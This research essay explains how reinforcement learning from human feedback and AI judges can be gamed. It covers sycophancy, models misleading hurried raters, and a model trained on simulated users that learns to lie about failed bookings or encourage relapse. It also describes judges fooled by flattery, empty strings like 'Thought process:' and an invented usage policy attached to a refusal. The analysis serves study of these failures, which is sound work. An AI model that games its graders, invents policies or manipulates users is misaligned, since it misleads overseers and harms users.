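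P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 percent. If A scores one point more, it is 73 percent, and if A scores two points more, 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, because people make slips even when one clip is obviously better. The policy then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, with people comparing two answers to the same prompt, and call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

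The reward model learns anything that helps predict raters' choices, including the raters' weaknesses. Suppose raters who see an honest answer and a flattering one choose the flattering one 60 percent of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. If the weight on that penalty is β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β). A policy that began by giving the two answers equally often would flatter 60 percent of the time with β = 1, matching the raters' choices, and 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1.

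This is a simple version of the mechanism that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, such as agreeing with a mistaken opinion. Raters do seem to favour sycophantic answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views.

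### How much raters decide for themselves

Developers often tell raters very little about what makes an answer better. When Anthropic collected one widely used dataset, it largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare these raters with judges and try to measure how much discretion the raters had.

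Researchers took 21 principles that one might want a chatbot to follow and asked GPT-4o which of two answers fitted each principle better, if either did. In 15 to 20 percent of pairs, the principles conflicted, so a rater had to decide which mattered more. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or none favoured either.

When the principles agreed on which answer was better, raters should have had an easy choice. They still chose the other answer 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4 percent in one from Peking University.

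Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The raters were not working from these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misread the answers. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, it went against the principles less than 1 percent of the time, but its ratings were largely being compared with its own readings of the answers.

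Consistent leanings among raters would do more harm than random choices, which tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Reward models for Anthropic's dataset went against the agreed principles 21 to 23 percent of the time, nearly as often as the raters did. Some of these violations will be the reward models' own mistakes, but a model cannot learn to predict pure noise, so the raters probably had leanings that it could copy.

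### The hand in front of the camera

A policy can also win approval by exploiting what a rater cannot see. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters approved, and training reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

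The robot learned this through many attempts, without any intent. The standard wasn't vague either, since whether a hand is holding an object is about as clear a question as a rater will get. But the raters were judging a picture, and improving the grasp was not the easiest way to improve the picture.

### Optimising past the peak

Even if raters never made a mistake, the reward model would be an imperfect copy of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against such a copy. Asking people to rate everything would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to score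 the results.

As a policy scored better with the smaller model, its gold score first rose and then fell. One method they tested was to have the policy write n answers and keep the one the smaller model liked best. They measured how far this moves the output from the policy's usual answers with a quantity called the KL divergence, which here equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score was close to

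R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the penalty weight above.) For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83. The score peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 150, then falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000, the largest number the researchers tried. The smaller model would give that last answer its highest score.

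The fall suggests that the smaller model's errors were worst among the answers it scored highest, perhaps because its training data contained few answers like them. If its score were just the gold score plus ordinary independent noise, selecting more strongly for that score would bring smaller and smaller gains, but it would not make answers worse.

Bigger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than guessing. A larger policy did not overoptimise noticeably more than a smaller one, which is somewhat reassuring as models grow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier research for usually taking the reward model as given and not examining how much optimisation its preference data can support.

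In these experiments the gold model judged every answer in place of a human, and its judgments were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how a policy exploits the differences between a rater and a copy of that rater. The robot hand instead exploited the raters' own errors, so more comparisons from the same raters would not have helped.

### Three minutes to check an answer

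*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary chatbot training makes a model's answers more convincing to people but no more correct. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read carefully in that time. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct decisions.

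The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built for this task and one from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they first watched raters at work, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set up training to reward a program for passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward in training | Rise in answers that raters approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
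|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged 58.5 percent of the reading answers, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The raters spent as much time on the answers as before, or slightly more.

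The trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and no longer argued for one option and then the other. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt had passed 58 percent, but raters immediately saw that it was wrong.

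These results became a standard example of how RLHF can go wrong, but the experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe going through the code and rerunning part of the training. The code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models were not given the passages at all. Under these conditions, a policy can improve its score only by becoming more persuasive, because being right does not raise it.

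They used a newer model, gave both models the full passage and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the tests with human raters or rerun the other two kinds of training. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

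Wen and colleagues defend their interpretation in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies also have to cut long texts, and say they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The human ratings are still informative, since real people did accept more wrong answers. But in the reading experiment, the policy could rarely find the truth and the scorer could never check it, so the policy could improve m but hardly x, in the notation of the first section. When the truth was available, correct answers scored well. The reading experiment is therefore a better guide to tasks that are beyond a model's ability, or that nobody can check, than to chatbot training in general.

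The programming result is probably more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problems in that task, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward was also a precise rule, to pass two particular tests. The policy gamed that rule, and people then fell for the same programs because they checked them in much the same way.

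### Finding the users who will say yes

Users usually reveal more about themselves to a model than paid raters do, and companies can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on conversations with users simulated by other language models.

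In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. They gave bad ratings when the model told them about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from booking at all.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs again. The researchers made most users independent people who gave low ratings to encouragement to give in, and the rest gullible people who liked it. Each conversation included some background on the user. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

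This resembles choosing a lenient court, as Johnson & Johnson did when it moved its case to Houston, except that the model could not choose whom it talked to. Instead, it detected which adjudicators were lenient and behaved differently with them. Its behaviour was closer to that of the banks that reported fewer bad loans under state supervision, or of the Chinese civil servants who worked on whatever their known evaluator cared about. In all these cases, even if most adjudicators are strict, they do not protect the public from what happens in front of the others.

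Targeting is also harder to notice than forum shopping. A company's choice of court is on the public record, but if 2 percent of users are gullible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a gullible user. The model trained with 2 percent gullible users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed in conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the total. This had little effect on the behaviour but improved the scores on those tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

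The study's main weakness is its simulated users, because nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. But the result doesn't depend on that share being large. Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit, since a policy with no information about its rater can only use tricks that work on raters in general. Not knowing who their evaluator was also restrained the Chinese civil servants. This protection weakens when raters talk to the model themselves, because the model can learn about them from what they write.

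### The update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company adds that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and so probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

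Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, though none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The trial with users could not have been a good check, because the update had already been trained on user ratings. If users reward flattery, they will reward it in both training and the trial, so the two results will agree. The expert testers gave a more independent measure of V, although they could report only an impression. The written standard was fine, since OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the people whose ratings counted weren't applying it.

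OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode is still the clearest case of training on approval affecting a product that people were using. The effect appeared within days, so users noticed it. Milder flattery might not have caused an outcry. A 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites, reports that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined towards prosocial behaviour and more dependent on the AI.

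### Twenty-seven entries in one contest

Companies also compete for approval directly. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. A high rank brings publicity, so companies have a reason to find out what voters like.

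*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests. It found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with models on the site, as they acknowledge.

Choosing the best of many scores helps even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other companies' models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine in between.

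Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is only noise. It added that any company may submit as many versions as it likes if there is capacity. The first point is correct but does not answer the objection, because a company that can pick among noisy scores will pick the highest. If each score has a 95 percent margin of about 20 points either way, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models should score about 20 points too high.

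Collecting fresh votes on the chosen version would remove this luck, but a company could still use private testing to find the version whose style voters prefer. A company that tries 27 versions and keeps the top scorer is selecting in the same way as Gao and colleagues, who sampled n answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one.

Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they collect. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30 percent. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of raising the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on a test built to resemble the site rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model gained little on other tasks. A general improvement should have raised those scores too, though some of the gain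 may be real, since the site's users ask for things that other people also want.

A later version of the site's policy (Arena, 2026) treats the score of an unreleased model as preliminary. The company must keep the model available to the site for at least 30 days and promise publicly to release it within two weeks of the score. These conditions make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use, but they do not limit how many versions a company tries first.

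### Remedies and what remains

The most successful fixes helped raters see the work more clearly or made it easier for the model to do the work well. White lines helped raters see the robot's hand. With full passages and a newer model, training that had rewarded empty persuasion improved accuracy instead. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. Training on correctness works when someone can look up the answer. It helps less with requests for advice, where people disagree about what a good answer is, and developers increasingly use an AI judge to do the rating instead.

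*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training. Its method stops the policy from agreeing with users more than it did before training, and otherwise keeps it as close as possible to what normal training would have produced. In the flattery example, the policy would still flatter half the time instead of 98 percent of the time. This prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but it cannot remove sycophancy the model already had. Somebody also has to decide what counts as agreement, and agreeing is sometimes correct because users are sometimes right.

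Models were still sycophantic in 2026. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research from the previous year in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100 percent of the time. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the problem gets worse when models are set up as agents. When a person asked a model to reconsider, it tended to treat the request as evidence that its first answer was wrong. The researchers could not look inside the models, but they think training on human ratings explains this well, since a request to reconsider usually follows a poor answer.

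It can be sensible for a model to give way when a user challenges its answer. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and its users challenge 60 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Then 60 percent of the challenged answers are wrong, so the model should take a challenge seriously. But a reviewer whose job is to question everything will challenge right and wrong answers at the same rate. Only 20 percent of the answers this reviewer challenges will be wrong, so a model that always gives way will abandon four right answers for every wrong one.

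Someone watching a single exchange cannot tell whether the model has corrected a mistake or just given in. Reviewers could test for this by challenging answers at random, including some they know to be correct, and counting how often the model abandons the correct answers.

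## AI judges asked for an overall verdict

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model grade the answers of the model they are training. The simplest method is to show this AI judge a request and an answer and ask how good the answer is. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9. They told it to consider mainly whether the answer carried out the request precisely, and then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, harmlessness and so on.

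A prompt like this is a standard, because the judge decides only when it reads an answer how much detail a helpful answer to that question needs and how many marks to deduct for a small inaccuracy. The judge also has less information than a court. No opposing lawyer points out what is wrong with the answer, and the judge usually cannot look anything up, so nearly all its information about the answer comes from the answer itself.

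### Asking for a better mark

A policy can therefore include remarks to the judge in its answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such remarks help when the answer is wrong in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. They then added persuasive sentences to the solutions, using seven techniques, including flattery, and had 14 AI judges mark them from 0 to 5. These sentences do not make a solution more correct, so a fair judge would not raise its mark.

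The table gives the results for four of the judges, each on six benchmarks.

| Technique | What the researchers added | Average mark rose (out of 24) | Size of the rise when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A mention of the effort made, in the hope of a fair mark in return | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | A claim that the judge has supported such reasoning before | 22 | 3.6% |
| Identity | A claim that a judge who values logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.3% |
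| Authority | A claim that an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% |
| Flattery | Praise for the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority | A claim that about 93 percent of people agree | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | A plea of difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% |

These effects were small. The largest was an 8 percent increase, when the claim of consistency raised GPT-3.5's average mark on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o's average mark rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and fell in the other 28, so the model may have penalised some of the attempts.

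Persuasion raised the marks only a little. Even without it, GPT-3.5 gave these wrong solutions about 4 marks out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. A solution with one slip may deserve some credit, but the judges' main weakness was probably that they missed the mistake or penalized it too lightly.

Combining two techniques had a larger effect, raising one judge's average by up to 10.6 percent. Hwang and colleagues also told that judge to ignore attempts to persuade it, which weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because it often repeated the persuasive language in its own reasons.

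Even a 1 or 2 percent rise in score can matter in training. Many developers use a method called GRPO, in which the policy answers the same request several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The method measures the difference in standard deviations. Suppose seven of eight answers score 3.0, and the eighth, identical except for a compliment to the judge, scores 3.1. The eighth is then about two and a half standard deviations above the average, just as if it had scored 5. Real answers also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect, but training can still pick up a small advantage that recurs thousands of times.

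### Approval for a colon

Some judges approve answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which its judge kept marking as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that "Thought Process:" came to make up 94 percent of the outputs.

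Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such strings, including a blank space, a full stop and a colon, on a range of judges. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and the string, and had to decide whether the string matched the answer. The researchers also measured how well some of the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

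| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not reported | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | not reported | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained by the researchers | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

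Vagueness cannot explain these failures, because the criterion was close to a rule. Few questions are clearer than whether a colon matches the answer "41". The judge misapplied the criterion, just as human raters misapplied theirs when a robot hand only seemed to be holding an object. Replacing a standard with a rule will not help much if the judge cannot be trusted to apply the rule.

The judges may have accepted the test strings because the prompt included the question. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 88 percent to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the correct answer, and approves. The researchers also retrained judges on 20,000 answers, each cut off after its first sentence and labelled incorrect. The retrained judges rejected nearly all the test strings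 on every benchmark, although none of the strings had appeared in those examples.

Some newer judges hardly have this weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer on seven judges. xVerify accepted each kind on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind.

Lyu and colleagues also asked which flaw a policy will find first. Training can reinforce a string only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates. For example, if a policy writes "{" in 3 percent of its answers and the judge accepts it half the time, "{" earns about 3.8 rewards in a batch of 256 answers. If the policy writes "Thought process:" in 1 percent and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, that string earns about 2.3. Training should therefore find "{" first,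 even though the judge accepts it less often. In all 12 of their main runs in which a policy exploited the judge, the string with the highest product came first. Ranking strings by the judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first string correctly in only 6 of those runs.

The researchers had to plant the strings in the policy's earlier training to get these results. Without this, the policy wrote one of them only 19 times in about 175,000 answers and did not exploit the judge in the 300 steps they ran. Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward, so a trick the judge accepts stands out from the group. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw that the policy never learns to exploit during training.

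Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from other studies. In one, a model still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent after normal training. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 86 percent to below 1 percent. The reversed rewards were far more common than the "python" error, but the model could not learn to trigger them.

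### A wrong sum in good prose

A judge without the correct answer has a harder task because it must assess the reasoning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gave judges a school mathematics problem and a solution, and asked only whether the final answer was correct. Wang then trained small policies against these judges.

When a Qwen2.5-3B model judged the smallest policy's answers, the share it accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. The wrong answers it accepted were fluent. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a larger judge approved the answer.

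The policy's wrong answers were well laid out, like the ones that persuaded hurried human raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It had not learned to use compliments or stock phrases. Wang also trained the policies on the correct answers. The larger policy then improved by about 5 percentage points, so the judge had probably held it back. The smaller one showed no clear improvement either way.

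Within a family of models, larger judges were harder to fool. When Wang replaced the 3B judge with a 7B one, acceptance of the smallest policy's answers rose only from 47 to 58 percent, and the policy's accuracy held steady. A more capable judge can check a sum, but it has less of an advantage with an essay, which has no sum to check.

### Training against a copy of the judge

Liu and colleagues studied general requests of this kind, using a design similar to Gao and colleagues' for reward models. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 answers. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then trained policies to earn high scores from those smaller models. gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

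Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned in writing first, and most of these had learned to do so by imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The table compares five of the judges and gives their agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
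| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, but without imitating the reference judge's | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies trained against the judges that did not reason showed ordinary reward hacking. Most ended up getting the top score of 9 from their own judge while the reference judge marked them down. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the researchers tried at four strengths, did not prevent it either.

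Rubrics did not stop the policies from gaming the small judge either. The reference judge wrote a separate rubric for each request, and the small judge used it both during its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 42 to 61, but added only about two points for a trained one.

The judges that had learned the reference judge's reasoning seemed to solve the problem until the researchers read the answers. Policies trained against these judges had improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, and the reference judge had confirmed the improvement.

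### The forbidden essay

One user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The model, trained from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, replied that it could not write essays "per platform policy" and offered other help. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note that it had correctly refused, and a usage policy that banned essays, texts of any set length and advice on habits.

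No such usage policy existed. But gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the refusal was correct because the policy disallowed the essay, and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The model consistently used the same strategy in the about 100 answers the researchers inspected.

Everything after the end-of-response line is useless to the user. It is an argument to the judge about what the request required. In the notation of the first section, x is a refusal to do a harmless task, and m is an invented law under which refusing was right. Hwang and colleagues' techniques were meant to raise the mark under the existing standard, whereas this model replaced the standard with one it had already met.

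The wording of the judge's prompt helped the answer succeed because it mentioned harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and refusing is the best response to some requests. A lawyer who cites a statute that doesn't exist will be caught when the other side looks it up. Here there was no other side to challenge the answer, and the judge had no way to check its claims about usage policies. A program that counted words would have failed the answer regardless of those claims.

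The model had more than a million graded attempts in which to find this strategy. GPT-5 followed the law in every run of the accident case, but nobody had revised those briefs to change its decision.

The table suggests why only some policies could fool the reference judge. A small judge that learned only to predict scores had its own flaws, and answers that exploited them did not fool the reference judge. A small judge that imitated the reference judge's reasoning probably copied its flaws as well, so answers that fooled the small judge also fooled the reference judge. Closer imitation made the gaming harder to detect because the reference judge was no longer an independent check.

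### A second opinion

The trick also worked on a judge that played no part in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the benchmark's 250 creative writing requests, the small Llama model scored 89.6 percent against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it refuses to write. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4.

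Liu and colleagues showed that the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1 but did not establish why. The most likely reason is that it does not depend on any quirk of gpt-oss-120b. Developers generally train chat models to respect usage policies and refuse some requests, and a model cannot tell from the text alone whether a policy is genuine. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together are worth only about two independent votes.

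The strategy did not work everywhere. Models that Liu and colleagues trained from two other starting points scored lower on the benchmark, and the Llama model scored only 39.1 percent on 500 harder requests, which include programming and mathematics. GPT-4.1 has to write its own answer to each of these harder requests before it compares the two models' answers, which may make a refusal look worse. The baseline was also a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, so the difference between the Llama model's two scores does not show how much that step matters.

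Another Llama model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, fooled GPT-4.1 even though GPT-4.1 wrote its own answer before judging. The Llama model scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder requests. Asked for a script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds, the Llama model supplied one and then restated the user's request with extra demands, including two exact headings and the word "done" at the end. GPT-4.1 mistook these demands for the user's, wrote its own answer to satisfy them, and marked the competing model down for ignoring them.

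### Why the warning failed

Liu and colleagues expected manipulation because they had seen some in earlier trials. In the prompt, they instructed the judge to check whether an answer was "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and, if so, to treat it as very poor. The reference judge checked the essay refusal and reported that it contained no adversarial content.

The warning is itself a standard, and the judge has to apply it after reading the answer. If the usage policy were real, quoting it would be helpful, not manipulative, so a judge that has already accepted the policy will find nothing to report. The warning was also in the prompt throughout training, so training selected for manipulations that the judge would miss despite the warning.

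The researchers later changed the prompt several times and even added rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. They had also placed markers around the answer to show the judge where it began and ended. The markers should have made it clear that the usage policy was part of the answer, but the judge still treated the policy as binding.

### Agreeing on how to read

Courts limit arguments about meaning partly by using settled methods of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with AI judges. The researchers adapted 56 principles from the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models and asked five judge models whether chatbot responses complied with each. For 20 of the principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.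 For the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85 percent.

The researchers then took the five principles that caused the most disagreement and gave all the judges the same method of interpreting them. Using 5,000 conversations, they tested 12 methods based on legal ones, such as reading the words narrowly or in light of their purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five judges agree and 0.97 when they split three to two. On all five principles, judges disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no assigned method. Almost any method reduced disagreement over a principle about not making assumptions about the user, but few did so for the one about humanity's benefit.

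Rewriting the principles worked better. In a separate test, He and colleagues had a single model apply all 12 methods, and used another model to revise the wording until the methods gave similar results. One principle required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version required only that they not "promote or condone" them, and average disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the new version requires less, since a response that has nothing to do with cruelty, such as a soup recipe, meets it but not the original. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not be the ones the rule's author wanted.

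The conversations came from a public collection of ordinary chatbot use, and no one in them was trying to win over a judge. The experiments therefore measure how much judges differ, not how easily someone could sway them.

A judge's agreement with people seems to offer little protection against persuasion. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but accepted five times as many empty answers. In Liu and colleagues' study, the judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still gamed it. Researchers usually measure agreement on ordinary answers, and training moves a policy's answers away from those. Agreement figures may not hold even for ordinary answers, because developers often tune a judge on a small sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80 percent of the time on the cases used to tune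 it, but 52 percent on the full set.

More agreement among judges could even make them easier to persuade. Suppose each of five judges has a 10 percent chance of accepting a bad answer, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the panel accepts the answer less than 1 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it accepts the answer 10 percent of the time. Giving every judge the same method probably makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. It also removes disagreement, which a developer can use as a signal to send an answer to a person.

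A fixed method leaves less room to argue about what a principle means, but it would not have helped with the forbidden essay, because the invented usage policy was clear. A judge told to read it narrowly would still have found that it banned the essay. Legal systems deal with this problem through separate rules about which texts count as law. The equivalent for an AI judge would be to give it the real usage policy and tell it to disregard any other, though gpt-oss-120b's failure to use the markers suggests that an instruction alone may not be enough.

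Researchers could measure how much a fixed method of interpretation helps by training one policy against judges that use one and another against judges that don't. People with plenty of time could then read the answers the judges approved and count how many did what the user asked.

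## AI judges given a written checklist

A developer can split a broad standard into a rubric of questions that need less interpretation, instead of telling an AI judge how to interpret the standard. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how such rubrics spread from testing models to training them. In the most finely divided rubrics, the judge decides only whether an answer meets each item, not how well. Developers often have a language model write a separate rubric for each request, then train the policy on the weighted score.

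### Scoring an answer about water

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of a rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. The table shows three of the rubric's items and how a judge might mark an invented answer.

| Item | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes clear that pure water's pH depends on temperature, so it can differ from 7 | 10 | Yes |
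| Mentions that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions | 9 | No |
| Notes that people should report a pH together with the temperature | 4 | Yes |

The score is the points earned divided by the points available, which here is (10 + 4)/23, or 0.61. Items can also carry negative points for things an answer should avoid, which reduce the points earned but don't change the points available.

Suppose the answer also claims that hot pure water is acidic. This is false, because pure water stays neutral even as its pH falls. None of the three items covers the mistake, so the score is still 0.61. If the checklist had included an item worth −6 for this claim, the score would be (14 − 6)/23, or 0.35.

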